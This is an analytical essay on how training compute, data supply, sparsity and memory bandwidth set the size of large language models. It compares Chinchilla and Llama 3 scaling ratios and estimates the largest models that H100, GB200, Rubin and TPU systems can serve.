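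The first row is unfair to Kaplan and colleagues, because Meta's budget was more than 40 times larger than the point where they expected their laws to fail. But for the same hardware and money, changes in the advice alone shrank the recommended model by a factor of at least 25 between 2020 and 2024.

Models stopped growing quickly after GPT-3 partly because GPT-3 was already too large for its training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters needs 3.85 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, about 12 times what GPT-3 received. If compute grew 5x a year, it would take about a year and a half to reach that level.

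The difference between 20 and 41 tokens per parameter probably has several causes. The best ratio depends on the quality of the data. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) cites work by DeepSeek which found that developers with better data should put more of their compute into a larger model. Tokens also vary in length. Llama 3's tokens average 3.94 characters and Llama 2's average 3.17, so Llama 3 typically splits the same text into fewer tokens.

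*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that all these ratios are for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers often train a smaller model for longer because it will be cheaper to serve.

### What sparsity adds

The square-root rule gives the total number of parameters in a dense model, but only the number of active parameters in a mixture of experts. The total for a mixture of experts is the number of active parameters multiplied by the sparsity.

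Abnar and colleagues, most of them at Apple, measured the benefit of sparsity. They trained models on compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP, with 0% to 98% of the experts inactive for each token. (At 8x sparsity, about 87% would be inactive.) They first found that the formula for training compute stays accurate for sparse models if N stands for active parameters.

At every compute budget, sparser models reached a lower loss. The best sparse model had more total parameters than the best dense one, but fewer active parameters, and it trained on more tokens.

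A convenient way to express the benefit is effective compute. If a sparse model does as well as a dense model trained with three times the compute, sparsity has tripled its effective compute. Abnar and colleagues do not give such multipliers, but their charts suggest about 3x at 8x sparsity and 6x at 30x sparsity. The best number of tokens per active parameter seems to rise by about the same factors. Starting from Llama 3's ratio for a dense model, that gives:

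| | Dense | 8x sparsity | 30x sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | 1x | about 3x | about 6x |
| Best tokens per active parameter | 40 | 120 | 240 |
| Tokens per total parameter | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Active parameters, compared with dense | 1x | 0.6x | 0.4x |
| Total parameters, compared with dense | 1x | 4.6x | 12x |

A sparse model needs more data per active parameter than a dense model because it has many other parameters to train. This extra capacity lets it keep learning from text that would add little to a dense model with the same number of active parameters. It needs less data per total parameter than a dense model does, and it takes less compute to process each token than a dense model of the same total size.

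Sparsity has diminishing returns. Raising it from 8x to 30x nearly quadruples the parameters stored for each active one but only doubles effective compute. These figures also leave out the extra memory and communication between chips that sparsity requires, because Abnar and colleagues counted only arithmetic. Their sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser ones with the same loss. Meta chose a dense design for Llama 3 because it expected training to be more stable.

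The results also change if something else caps the total number of parameters. Abnar and colleagues found that each total size then has a best sparsity, which generally falls as training compute grows. A developer that has more compute but can't store a larger model should therefore use more of the model's parameters for each token.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives a rough check against a real model. It has a sparsity of 33 and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 670 for each of its 49 billion active parameters. With the same compute and 240 tokens per active parameter, the best size would be about 82 billion active and 2.7 trillion total parameters. DeepSeek's model is about 60% of that size, as one would expect if the company wanted it to be cheap to serve. But an error in the figure of 240 could also explain the difference.

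### An example with the largest known budget

The highest published estimate of training compute is 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra. We assume a sparsity of 8x and 120 tokens per active parameter. Dividing the compute by 6 × 120 = 720 gives 1.3 × 10²⁴, and the square root of that is about 1.1 trillion active parameters. The model would have eight times as many parameters in total, or about 9 trillion, and would train on 137 trillion tokens.

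Other reasonable assumptions give quite different answers:

| Assumptions | Tokens per active parameter | Sparsity | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, Chinchilla's ratio | 20 | 1x | 2.8 trillion | 2.8 trillion | 56 trillion |
| Dense, Llama 3's ratio | 40 | 1x | 2.0 trillion | 2.0 trillion | 79 trillion |
| Sparse, less data | 60 | 8x | 1.6 trillion | 13 trillion | 97 trillion |
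| **Sparse, central case** | **120** | **8x** | **1.1 trillion** | **9 trillion** | **137 trillion** |
| Sparse, more data | 240 | 8x | 0.8 trillion | 6.5 trillion | 194 trillion |
| Very sparse | 240 | 30x | 0.8 trillion | 24 trillion | 194 trillion |
| Same ratio and sparsity as DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 670 | 33x | 0.5 trillion | 16 trillion | 325 trillion |

Active parameters vary by a factor of about six across the table and total parameters by a factor of 12. The compute estimate may be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, but parameter counts scale with the square root of compute, so they would change only by a factor of 1.7. The total depends most on sparsity. Moving from the central case to 30x sparsity raises the total from 9 to 24 trillion, even though the model then needs twice as much data per active parameter.

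These are the sizes that would make the best use of the compute, and OpenAI may well have chosen a smaller model.

### When developers run out of new data

The central case needs 137 trillion tokens, about three times the 45 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much usable text they have. If they have 200 trillion unique tokens, a model with 8x sparsity and 120 tokens per active parameter would need all of them at a training budget of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, only about twice the estimate for Astra. A model with 30x sparsity and 240 tokens per active parameter would need all of them at 10²⁷ FLOP.

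In general, the shortage begins at a budget of 6U²/r, where U is the number of unique tokens. Because U is squared, the date of the shortage is hard to predict. In the 8x case, the shortage would begin at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 100 trillion unique tokens, so Astra would already be past it. With 400 trillion, it would begin at 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

A developer with more compute can train on the same data more than once or build a model with more parameters than would otherwise be best. The table shows these options for a model with 8x sparsity trained with 10²⁸ FLOP, about ten times the estimate for Astra. The best dataset size would be 447 trillion tokens, 2.2 times the assumed supply.

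| Response to the shortage | Active parameters | Total parameters | Passes through the data | Growth in size for 5x more compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the data | 3.7 trillion | 30 trillion | 2.2 | 2.2x |
| Split the shortfall equally | 5.6 trillion | 45 trillion | 1.5 | 3.3x |
| Enlarge the model | 8.3 trillion | 67 trillion | 1 | 5x |

Scarce data can therefore make models larger and make their size depend more strongly on hardware. When data are plentiful, active parameters grow as compute to the power 0.5. If developers split the data shortfall equally between repeated data and a larger model, the power rises to 0.75. If they never repeat data, it rises to 1, because all additional compute goes into a larger model.

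It is unclear which of these responses works best. Hoffmann and colleagues never trained on the same data twice, so their results don't show how well repetition works. If training on the same text a few times is nearly as good as training on new text, developers have little reason to build oversized models, which are expensive to serve. Developers may also find more data, for example by generating text with models or by using images and video. But Hoffmann and colleagues expected larger datasets to help only if the data was high quality.

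Data scarcity also makes sparsity less attractive, since sparse models need more data for each active parameter. At 10²⁸ FLOP, a model with 30x sparsity would need 3.2 times the assumed data supply, compared with 2.2 times at 8x. A data shortage could therefore lead developers to use more active parameters but less sparsity, so the total number of parameters might rise or fall.

### Can these laws predict much larger models?

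Researchers disagree about whether the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays roughly constant as compute grows. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that the ratio rises steadily. The paper derives a scaling law called Farseer from about 1,000 models, trained using roughly 3 million hours on H100 chips. In Farseer, the rate at which extra data reduce the loss depends on the model's size, whereas Chinchilla's formula assumes that the rate is the same for models of every size.

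Farseer predicted the results of runs outside the range used to fit it with an average error of 0.5%, compared with 2.7% for Chinchilla's formula. These runs included a model with 25 billion parameters. Li and colleagues conclude that 20 tokens per parameter is about right only for budgets of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP and too low for larger ones.

Recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 were trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. This is weak evidence about the best ratio for training, because many developers train for longer to make a model cheaper to serve. The largest Llama model is a better test, because Meta aimed to make the best use of its training compute. It used about twice as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla, with 66 times as much compute.

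Farseer may also predict better partly because it is more flexible, with nine adjustable numbers to Chinchilla's five. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Chinchilla's main results hold up and that the best ratio may be even more constant than the original analysis suggested.

Meta's results fall between the two positions. In its fit, the optimal number of tokens grows as compute to the power 0.53 and the optimal model size as compute to the power 0.47. The ratio of tokens to parameters therefore rises slowly, from about 25 at 10²² FLOP to 41 at Meta's budget and about 50 at the compute estimated for Astra. This kind of rise seems the most likely, and it would barely change the example above. At 8x sparsity, the ratio would triple from 50 to 150 tokens per active parameter, and the model would have 1.0 trillion active parameters instead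 of 1.1 trillion.

A more serious problem is that the models people want to predict use far more compute than the experiments. Astra's estimated training compute is 94,000 times the largest budget in Meta's scaling experiments and nearly a million times the largest in the study of sparsity. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of scaling experiments, including Llama 3's, and looked for different versions of Chinchilla's formula that fit the data at least as well as the standard method's answer. When these versions were extended to only 300 times the largest budget in the data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

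Some of that disagreement comes from the standard method, which often misses the best fit. But in an artificial example, two versions within 1% of the best fit still disagreed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei studied predictions of loss rather than of the best model size, but the same fitted numbers determine both, so the best size is probably uncertain too.

These are the most extreme versions that fit the data, and a typical forecast may do much better. Meta predicted its largest model's score on a reasoning benchmark from its small scaling runs and its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which used about a fiftieth as much training compute. The prediction was slightly too low.

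A developer that misjudges the best size may also lose little performance. Meta found that the curve of loss against model size becomes flatter around its minimum as training compute grows, so a model somewhat larger or smaller than the best size does almost as well. Developers can therefore rely more safely on an uncertain scaling law, but training compute alone does not tie them closely to one size.

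## How memory limits the size of a model that can be served

Memory limits total parameters more directly than training compute does. A system has to read nearly all of a large model from high-bandwidth memory each time it generates one token for each of its users, so a larger model runs more slowly unless the hardware can read faster. In 2024, the eight-chip servers that most companies used could serve roughly 1.3 trillion parameters at a comfortable speed, less than a third of the size the largest training budgets may have justified. The 72-chip racks that followed raised the figure to more than 20 trillion. Developers can exceed these sizes if they accept slower service or build more complicated systems.

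### Reading the model for every token

A model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, but it must write its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chips fetch the parameters from HBM again, since the memory on the processor itself is far too small to hold them.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the top speed for a single user is the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights. A 70-billion-parameter dense model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, so at the H100's bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, the model can generate at most 24 tokens per second. An 8-billion-parameter model on a phone, stored at 4 bits and read at 77 gigabytes per second, is limited to about 19 tokens per second, and faster arithmetic would not raise either limit.

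In his 2026 lecture with Patel, Reiner Pope extended this reasoning to many users with two equations. They describe one pass through the model, which produces one new token for every conversation in a batch:

compute time = batch size × active parameters / multiplications per second

memory time = (total parameters + batch size × conversation length × cache per token) / memory bandwidth

The second equation measures parameters and cache in bytes. The chips can calculate and read at the same time, so a pass takes at least as long as the slower of the two.

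The second equation uses total parameters because even a small batch needs nearly all the experts. If each token activates one expert in eight, 24 tokens will on average use about 96% of the experts. One of Patel's flashcards for the lecture gives active parameters as the minimum that the chips have to read, which is right only for a single conversation.

### Why providers serve thousands of users at once

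Sharing each reading among many users makes a large difference to the cost. As an example, take a model with 10 trillion total and 1.3 trillion active parameters, stored at 4 bits on one GB200 rack. Each conversation has a cache of 0.2 gigabytes, and the rack costs $1.84 an hour per chip, SemiAnalysis's estimate. With every chip at its peak speed, the equations give:

| Conversations in the batch | Time per pass | Tokens per second for each user | Rack cost per million tokens |
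|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8.7 ms | 115 | $13 |
| 240 | 8.8 ms | 114 | $1.30 |
| 2,400 | 9.5 ms | 105 | $0.15 |
| 24,000 | 87 ms | 12 | $0.13 |

Going from 24 conversations to 2,400 cuts the cost by about 99% and barely affects speed. Another tenfold increase saves very little and makes the service nine times slower, because arithmetic now takes up the time and every extra token adds to it. (Real costs are several times higher, since chips do not reach their peak speeds.)

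Pope also explained this way the "fast modes" that some companies sell, which cost six times as much for 2.5 times the speed. Smaller batches finish sooner, but fewer users split the cost of reading the model's weights. He did not expect a very cheap "slow mode", because a larger batch doesn't reduce the arithmetic or cache reading needed for each user.

The most economical batch size is roughly where compute time equals memory time. Pope calculated this size, leaving out the cache, as about 300 conversations times the model's sparsity, or 2,400 at 8x sparsity. The 300 is a ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth, which he described as fairly stable across chip generations. But Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic speed has grown faster than its bandwidth, so its ratio is about 450 to 650 and it needs larger batches.

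A large company can easily fill such a batch. Pope estimated that a system with 2,000 conversations per batch produces about 128,000 tokens per second, around a thousandth of the traffic Google had reported for Gemini.

The KV cache is harder to share because each conversation has its own. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reported that Llama 3.1 405B stores 516 kilobytes per token and DeepSeek-V3 only 70. For 2,400 conversations of 100,000 tokens each, Llama would need 124 terabytes and DeepSeek-V3 would need 17, both more than a GB200 rack holds. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would need 0.2 terabytes for its main cache, at 890 bytes per token. Smaller caches have therefore freed a lot of memory for parameters.

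The example above assumes a cache of about 2 kilobytes per token. Pope estimated a similar figure, 1.7 kilobytes, from Gemini's prices, which rise by half for prompts above 200,000 tokens. He assumed that the model has 100 billion active parameters and that 200,000 tokens is the length at which reading the cache starts to take longer than the arithmetic.

### Keeping experts together and splitting layers

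A system that serves a mixture of experts usually puts different experts on different chips. At every layer, each token is sent to the chips that hold its chosen experts and the results are sent back, so any chip may have to send data to any other.

Nvidia's racks suit this traffic because every chip can reach every other through a switch. If a company spreads one layer's experts evenly over two racks, about half of the traffic has to leave the rack on links about eight times slower. Kozyrakis (2025) found in *Efficient LLM Inference* that chips also have to spend only around one microsecond per exchange waiting to synchronise, or the high memory bandwidth is wasted.

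A pipeline sends much less data between racks than spreading each layer's experts across them, because a token crosses the slow link once per stage instead of visiting several experts on other racks at every layer. Pope calculates that the slow link keeps up if two times the number of active experts times the number of layers per rack is at least eight. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight experts, plus one that all tokens share, so it would meet this condition with one layer per rack.

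Adding a second rack to a pipeline increases memory capacity, but it doesn't let the chips read the model any faster, because a token has to finish with one rack before the next can start on it. Chips within one rack can all read at once, which is why Pope thought that larger scale-up systems mattered more for their combined bandwidth than for their capacity.

A pipeline also doesn't reduce the memory each rack needs for the KV cache. With four racks, each one stores the cache for only a quarter of the layers. But the company needs four batches in progress at once to keep all four racks busy, so each rack stores as much cache as a single rack running the whole model would.

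### The largest model at 80 tokens per second

With these rules, we can estimate how large a model a given system can serve. Suppose a company wants to send each user 80 tokens per second, which leaves 12.5 milliseconds per token. Many models now predict several tokens at once, then check them in a single pass. If this triples the speed of writing, a pass can take 37.5 milliseconds.

Suppose also that 4-bit parameters fill half of the HBM and the KV cache fills the rest. Let t be the time it takes to read a full HBM, and N the number of scale-up systems in the pipeline. During one pass:

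- The N systems read their parameters one after another, which takes N × t/2.
- Each system stores the caches of N batches but reads only the one it is working on, which takes 1/N of t/2. Over all N systems, this adds up to t/2.

The whole pass therefore has to satisfy:

(N + 1) × t/2 ≤ 37.5 ms

A GB200 chip has 192 gigabytes of HBM and reads 8 terabytes per second, so the time t to read all of its memory is 24 milliseconds. Two racks need 36 milliseconds and three would need 48, which is too long, so the number of racks N is 2. Each rack has 13.8 terabytes of memory, so half of the memory in two racks is also 13.8 terabytes. That holds 27.6 trillion parameters at half a byte each.

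| System | HBM per system | Time to read it (t) | Systems in the pipeline (N) | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 0.64 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| Eight H200s | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 13.8 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27.6 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 20.7 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20.7 trillion |
| Rubin rack | 20.7 TB | 15 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |

The Rubin figure uses the final bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second, which NVIDIA (2026) gives in a November blog post about memory use. At that bandwidth, four racks take exactly 37.5 milliseconds, which is all the time allowed.

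If cache fills half of the HBM, as assumed here, the GB300 can serve only a smaller model than the GB200, despite having 50% more memory. The two chips have the same bandwidth, so the GB300 takes longer to read its larger cache. A company could instead use two GB300 racks, put the same amounts of parameters and active cache on each as on a GB200 rack, and serve the same 27.6 trillion parameters, with paused conversations kept in the remaining third of the memory. Similarly, two H200 servers could handle about 2 trillion parameters instead of 1.1 trillion.

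So at a fixed speed, the limit comes mostly from the bandwidth of one scale-up system. In 37.5 milliseconds, a GB200 rack can read 21.6 terabytes, or 43 trillion 4-bit parameters, and that is the most it could serve at 80 tokens per second even with no cache to read. Extra racks would not raise this number. (It also means that the reported memory cuts to Rubin Ultra would matter less for model size than they seem to, provided its bandwidth stays high.)

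### Servable sizes and the sizes that training compute favours

Memory limits a model's size only if the developer has enough training compute to want a larger one. The next table compares the model size that memory can serve with the size that training compute supports, assuming 8x sparsity and 120 tokens per active parameter, as in the earlier example for GPT-6 Astra. The servable sizes are for systems that companies had mostly installed by each year.

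| Year | Largest training budget (FLOP, assumed) | Best active parameters | Best total parameters | Servable at 80 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 170 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 530 billion | 4.2 trillion | 1.1–1.3 trillion |
| 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 0.9 trillion | 7 trillion | 27.6 trillion |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 trillion | about 10 trillion | 20.7–27.6 trillion |
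| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |

On these figures, memory and training compute allowed about the same model size in 2023. In 2024, the best model for the available compute was more than three times the largest size that could be served at the target speed. From 2025 on, the new racks could serve models two to four times as large as the compute justified. The compute-based size for 2027 is somewhat inflated because it assumes developers will run short of new data and respond partly by enlarging the model.

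The training budgets are the weakest part of the comparison. They are based on three months of training at 40% of peak speed, on about 32,000 H100s for the 2024 models and 200,000 for the 2026 models. The 2026 budget is close to the published estimate for Astra, but the 2024 budget is five times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. With Meta's budget, the best total would have been about 1.8 trillion parameters, which two H200 servers could just about have served. Memory was therefore a serious constraint in 2024 only for developers using considerably more compute than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

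Those developers could also have used less sparsity. At 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 40 tokens per parameter, the best dense model has 0.9 trillion parameters, which would have fitted in memory. But it would have needed more arithmetic for every token and lacked the roughly threefold gain in effective compute that 8x sparsity provides. In 2024, memory mainly limited the number of inactive parameters a model could have.

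The practical size limit also depends on what hardware is available when a model is released. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, before many companies had GB200 racks. If it had been a 7-trillion-parameter model running on H100 servers, it would have generated at most about 20 tokens per second.

### Slower service

A target of 80 tokens per second is demanding. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the usual target for interactive services as 50 to 100 milliseconds per token, or 10 to 20 tokens per second. A company that accepts lower speeds can use a longer pipeline. The table shows the highest speed per user, assuming the same threefold gain from predicting several tokens and the same time for reading the cache. The number of servers or racks in the pipeline is in brackets.

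| Total parameters | H100 servers | GB200 racks | Rubin racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 trillion | 33 (7) | 192 (1) | 333 (1) |
| 10 trillion | 15 (16) | 145 (1) | 270 (1) |
| 30 trillion | 5 (47) | 79 (3) | 163 (2) |
| 100 trillion | under 2 (157) | 30 (8) | 69 (5) |

These are upper limits because they leave out arithmetic and network delays. Even so, the 4.2-trillion-parameter model that was too large for 2024 could have run on seven H100 servers at up to 33 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read.

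It is slow for a reasoning model, though. A model that writes 50,000 tokens before it answers takes about 10 minutes at 80 tokens per second and 25 minutes at 33. The limit on serving also affects part of training, because developers train reasoning models by having them write many long solutions. Zhao and colleagues call the speed of this step a critical bottleneck. This limit probably became more of a problem once reasoning models arrived in late 2024, since users of earlier chatbots rarely needed such long outputs.

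### Fewer predicted tokens, more bits and network delays

The threefold gain from predicting several tokens may be too optimistic. DeepSeek-V3 predicts one extra token per pass, and Zhao and colleagues found that this guess is right 80–90% of the time, which lets the model generate text 1.8 times as fast. Predicting more tokens could help further, but later guesses are harder to get right. If the gain were 1.8x instead of 3x, every speed in the table would fall by 40%. A 10-trillion-parameter model on a GB200 rack would reach 87 tokens per second, and a 30-trillion-parameter model would reach 47.

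Storing parameters at 8 bits instead of 4 doubles the time it takes to read them and halves the size of the largest model that can be served, to about 14 trillion parameters for the GB200 and 41 trillion for Rubin. A model with 10 trillion parameters would then reach about 100 tokens per second on GB200 racks with the threefold gain, but only 61 with the 1.8x gain. So the finding that memory did not limit model size in 2026 holds if parameters are stored at 8 bits or if the gain is only 1.8x, but not if both are true.

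NVIDIA's 4-bit format takes an average of 4.5 bits per parameter, because each group of 16 values shares an 8-bit scale factor. This alone lowers the GB200 limit from 27.6 trillion to 24.5 trillion parameters.

Network delays are less certain. Pope guessed that each step from rack to rack takes a few milliseconds, but said he could be wrong by a factor of ten. Zhao and colleagues measured only 3 to 6 microseconds between servers, but for very small messages. A real batch carries more data. With 2,400 tokens, each represented by a vector the size of DeepSeek-V3's, it is about 34 megabytes, which takes 0.7 milliseconds over a single 50-gigabyte-per-second link and much less if the rack's chips share the transfer.

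If each step took 2 milliseconds, the company would have to shorten the four-rack Rubin pipeline to three racks, and the largest model it could serve would shrink from 83 to 62 trillion parameters. On a two-rack GB200 pipeline, the delay would slightly exceed the 1.5 milliseconds to spare, and the company could compensate by storing a little less cache.

### Spreading experts over many servers

DeepSeek spreads the experts of a single layer over many eight-chip servers connected by ordinary network links, which the calculation rules out. The servers all read their experts at the same time, so together they provide the memory bandwidth of a large scale-up system.

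Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast this could be in theory. Each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token is represented by about 7,000 numbers, which are sent to nine experts at 1 byte per number and returned at 2 bytes per number. Sending all 32 tokens both ways over a link of 50 gigabytes per second takes 121 microseconds. The system alternates between two batches to keep the chips busy, so each layer takes 242 microseconds. The model's 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds, which gives 67 tokens per second before any gain from predicting extra tokens.

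With the faster links of a GB200 rack, the same calculation gives more than 1,200 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues note that nobody has tested this figure, and both figures leave out most of the arithmetic. But 67 tokens per second is enough for a useful product, and the 1.8x gain raises it to 120. An expert layer can therefore extend beyond one scale-up system, at least for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size.

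Because the links between servers are slow, DeepSeek had to train DeepSeek-V3 so that each token uses experts on at most four servers, even when the best-matching experts are spread over all eight. When several of a token's experts are on the same server, the token crosses the slow network once and then moves between that server's chips on faster internal links.

The method becomes harder to use as active parameters grow. DeepSeek-V3 has only 37 billion, while the 2024 model in the comparison has 530 billion, about 14 times as many. If that model had the same number of layers as DeepSeek-V3, the list of numbers representing each token would be nearly four times as long. A pass would then take about 56 milliseconds, which allows 18 tokens per second, or 54 with the threefold gain. The rate of 54 is still higher than the 33 from a pipeline of H100 servers, though both figures are theoretical.

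Adding more experts, by contrast, does not increase the traffic per token as long as each token is still sent to nine of them. A company can therefore keep raising total parameters by adding servers, provided it has enough users to keep all the experts busy.

### Google's larger systems

Google has connected its TPUs in large groups for years, so the limits of Nvidia's eight-chip servers never applied to it in the same way. Patel suggested this might explain why Gemini had seemed to be ahead. Pope was unsure and said higher sparsity, better model designs or better data could also be responsible.

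According to Creative Strategies' *Google’s TPU Strategy Offers a Clearer View of the Next AI Bottleneck*, Google serves models on groups of 256 Ironwood chips, the current generation, with about 49 terabytes of HBM per group. Half of that memory would hold about 25 trillion parameters at 8 bits each. Groups of the next serving chip, TPU 8i, will have up to 1,152 chips and 332 terabytes of HBM.

Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) report in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that the TPU 8i has 288 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 8.6 terabytes per second. Reading all of that memory would take 33 milliseconds, so the formula allows one group and a model of 332 trillion 4-bit parameters, four times as many as for a pipeline of four Rubin racks.

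The practical limit is probably much lower, because the chips in such a group do not all connect through one switch, and data may have to pass through several chips. Partly for this reason, Google redesigned the network for the TPU 8i, cutting the longest route in a group of 1,024 chips from 16 steps to seven. Gupta and Mugazambi say this reduces delays by up to 50% in tasks that need a lot of communication.

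Customers can't rent these chips yet. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed the TPU 8i as "coming soon" in November 2026. The Ironwood figure is therefore a better guide to what Google could serve in 2026. It is similar to the figures for Nvidia's racks.

### Chips that avoid HBM

Cerebras and Groq build chips that keep the parameters in SRAM, very fast memory on the processor itself. Reading them takes so little time that a token can pass through a long chain of chips and still arrive quickly. The limit on pipeline length from the HBM formula therefore hardly applies to these chips.

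But SRAM takes up much more silicon per byte. A TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of SRAM, less than a seven-hundredth of its HBM. Cerebras's WSE-3, a single chip made from a whole silicon wafer, has 44 gigabytes, and Groq's first chip had 230 megabytes. A 10-trillion-parameter model takes up 5 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it would need at least 114 of the Cerebras wafers or nearly 22,000 of the Groq chips, not counting the KV cache. The same parameters fit in less than half of a GB200 rack.

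Kozyrakis compared several kinds of memory and concluded that designs based on DRAM, which includes HBM, have a fundamental advantage in output per dollar and per watt. He works at NVIDIA, which sells such designs, but the numbers above support his conclusion for very large models. SRAM systems make the most sense for customers who will pay a lot for speed.

### A ceiling or a rising price?

Larger models cost more to serve because they need more memory, but companies have already exceeded the supposed limits on size. In 2023, OpenAI reportedly served GPT-4 with 1.8 trillion parameters, above the calculated limit of 1.3 trillion. It charged $60 per million output tokens. Zhao and colleagues mention software that runs all of DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server that costs about $10,000 and has one consumer GPU. Most of the model's 671 billion parameters can stay in slower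 memory because each token for a single user needs only 37 billion of them. Such a server would be impractical for thousands of users, who would together need all the experts at once.

At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, Google's engineers said that the cost of serving rises quickly as users demand faster responses, according to ServeTheHome. A larger model costs more to serve at any given speed, and beyond some size, HBM chips of that generation can't reach that speed at any cost.

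A company also needs more users. By Pope's rule, a model with 100 trillion total and 1.3 trillion active parameters needs about 23,000 conversations in each batch to be economical. A pipeline of eight GB200 racks needs eight batches at a time, or about 185,000 conversations. Google or OpenAI could fill such a system, but a small company could not.

Splitting a model into a pipeline across racks also adds engineering work. Patel's flashcards give the example of Kimi's models, in which a block of layers can use the results of all the earlier blocks, which is awkward when those blocks sit on different racks. A pipeline can therefore rule out promising designs or slow down the researchers who want to try them.

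How much a larger model slows down depends on the hardware. On H100 servers, going from 1.3 to 4.2 trillion parameters cuts the highest speed from 83 to 33 tokens per second. On a GB200 rack, the same change cuts it only from 229 to 192, and the speed does not fall below 80 until the model has nearly 30 trillion parameters. For a company with the newer racks, memory therefore reduces speed only slightly at the model sizes known or rumoured in 2026.

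## Is hardware the main reason models are the size they are?

Hardware was probably the main reason the leading models of 2024 were so small, because large models were slow and expensive to serve on eight-chip servers. It explains much less about the size of the leading models in 2026, most of which seem to be far smaller than the available hardware could train and serve. Their size is due more to better training methods and the savings from serving a smaller model.

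### The case for hardware

The timing is consistent with hardware limiting model size. GPT-4, at its reported 1.8 trillion parameters, was already a little too large for the servers of 2023. The standard server still had eight chips in 2024, and that year's leading models probably had only a few hundred billion parameters. Companies installed 72-chip racks during 2025, and by 2026 several developers had models with well over a trillion parameters.

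In *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, Vladimir Nesov (2026) considers 2024 the year when serving systems limited models most. He also gives a reason to expect models to grow once larger systems arrive. Most of the cost of a token depends on active parameters and the KV cache, so adding inactive parameters costs a company little until reading them slows the model down. He sees little reason for companies to stop well short of that point.

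The limit in 2024 may have been lower than the calculated 1.1–1.3 trillion parameters. That figure assumes 4-bit weights and a threefold gain from predicting several tokens at once, and many providers probably had neither. With 8-bit weights and one token per pass, eight H100s can read at most about 335 billion parameters 80 times a second. Erdil's estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (200 and 400 billion) are close to this, but partly because he derived them from speeds and prices on the same kind of hardware. Li's estimate of 390 billion for GPT-4o is better evidence because it depends only on the model's knowledge.

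However, the eight-chip server predates 2024. The H100 version had as much memory as the A100 version of 2020 and read it 1.7 times as fast. Serving hardware improved while models shrank, so something besides hardware must also have changed.

### Erdil's reasons for the shrinkage

Erdil thinks the main change was in demand. Until GPT-4's release in March 2023, developers chose the model size that took the least training compute for a given level of capability. Then far more people used the models than developers had expected, and serving them became a large part of the cost. That favoured smaller models trained on more data.

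Distillation made small models better. In its simplest form, a large model generates a high-quality dataset and a small model trains on it. More complex methods also use the large model's internal values, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models.

He also points to the Chinchilla correction, but this explains model sizes in the years after GPT-3 better than it explains why models shrank after GPT-4. Hoffmann and colleagues published their results a year before GPT-4 came out, and GPT-4 was probably not much larger than the roughly 1.4 trillion parameters that suited its compute.

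Erdil's other two reasons concern new uses for compute. A reasoning model might write ten hidden tokens for each one it shows, so faster generation became more valuable. Developers also started using models to generate training data, which lets them put more compute into each training token without enlarging the model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo similarly learned from games it had played against itself.

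| Reason | Is it a hardware cost under another name? |
|---|---|
| Demand for cheap service | Mostly yes, because every token takes chip time, but it was demand that changed |
| Distillation | No, although developers use it mainly to save chip time |
| Chinchilla correction | No, it changed the best use of the same hardware |
| Reasoning at length | Mostly yes, because memory bandwidth limits how fast a large model can write |
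| Synthetic data | Partly, because generating data competes with model size for the same chips |

Much of Erdil's account therefore depends on hardware costs. But if every decision to save chip time counts as a hardware limit, then hardware limits nearly everything an AI company does, and we learn little about model size in particular. Hardware should count as the limit only if better chips would have changed the decision. Better chips would have made it easier to serve a large reasoning model quickly, for example, but GPT-3's ratio of data to parameters would still have been a poor one.

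### Why companies train small models for so long

Serving a token takes two FLOP per active parameter, compared with six for training on one. For a model with N active parameters that trains on D tokens and then processes T tokens for its users:

total compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

Training compute alone determines the best size only if T is small. Otherwise a company can save money by making N smaller and D larger, even though the model then takes more compute to train.

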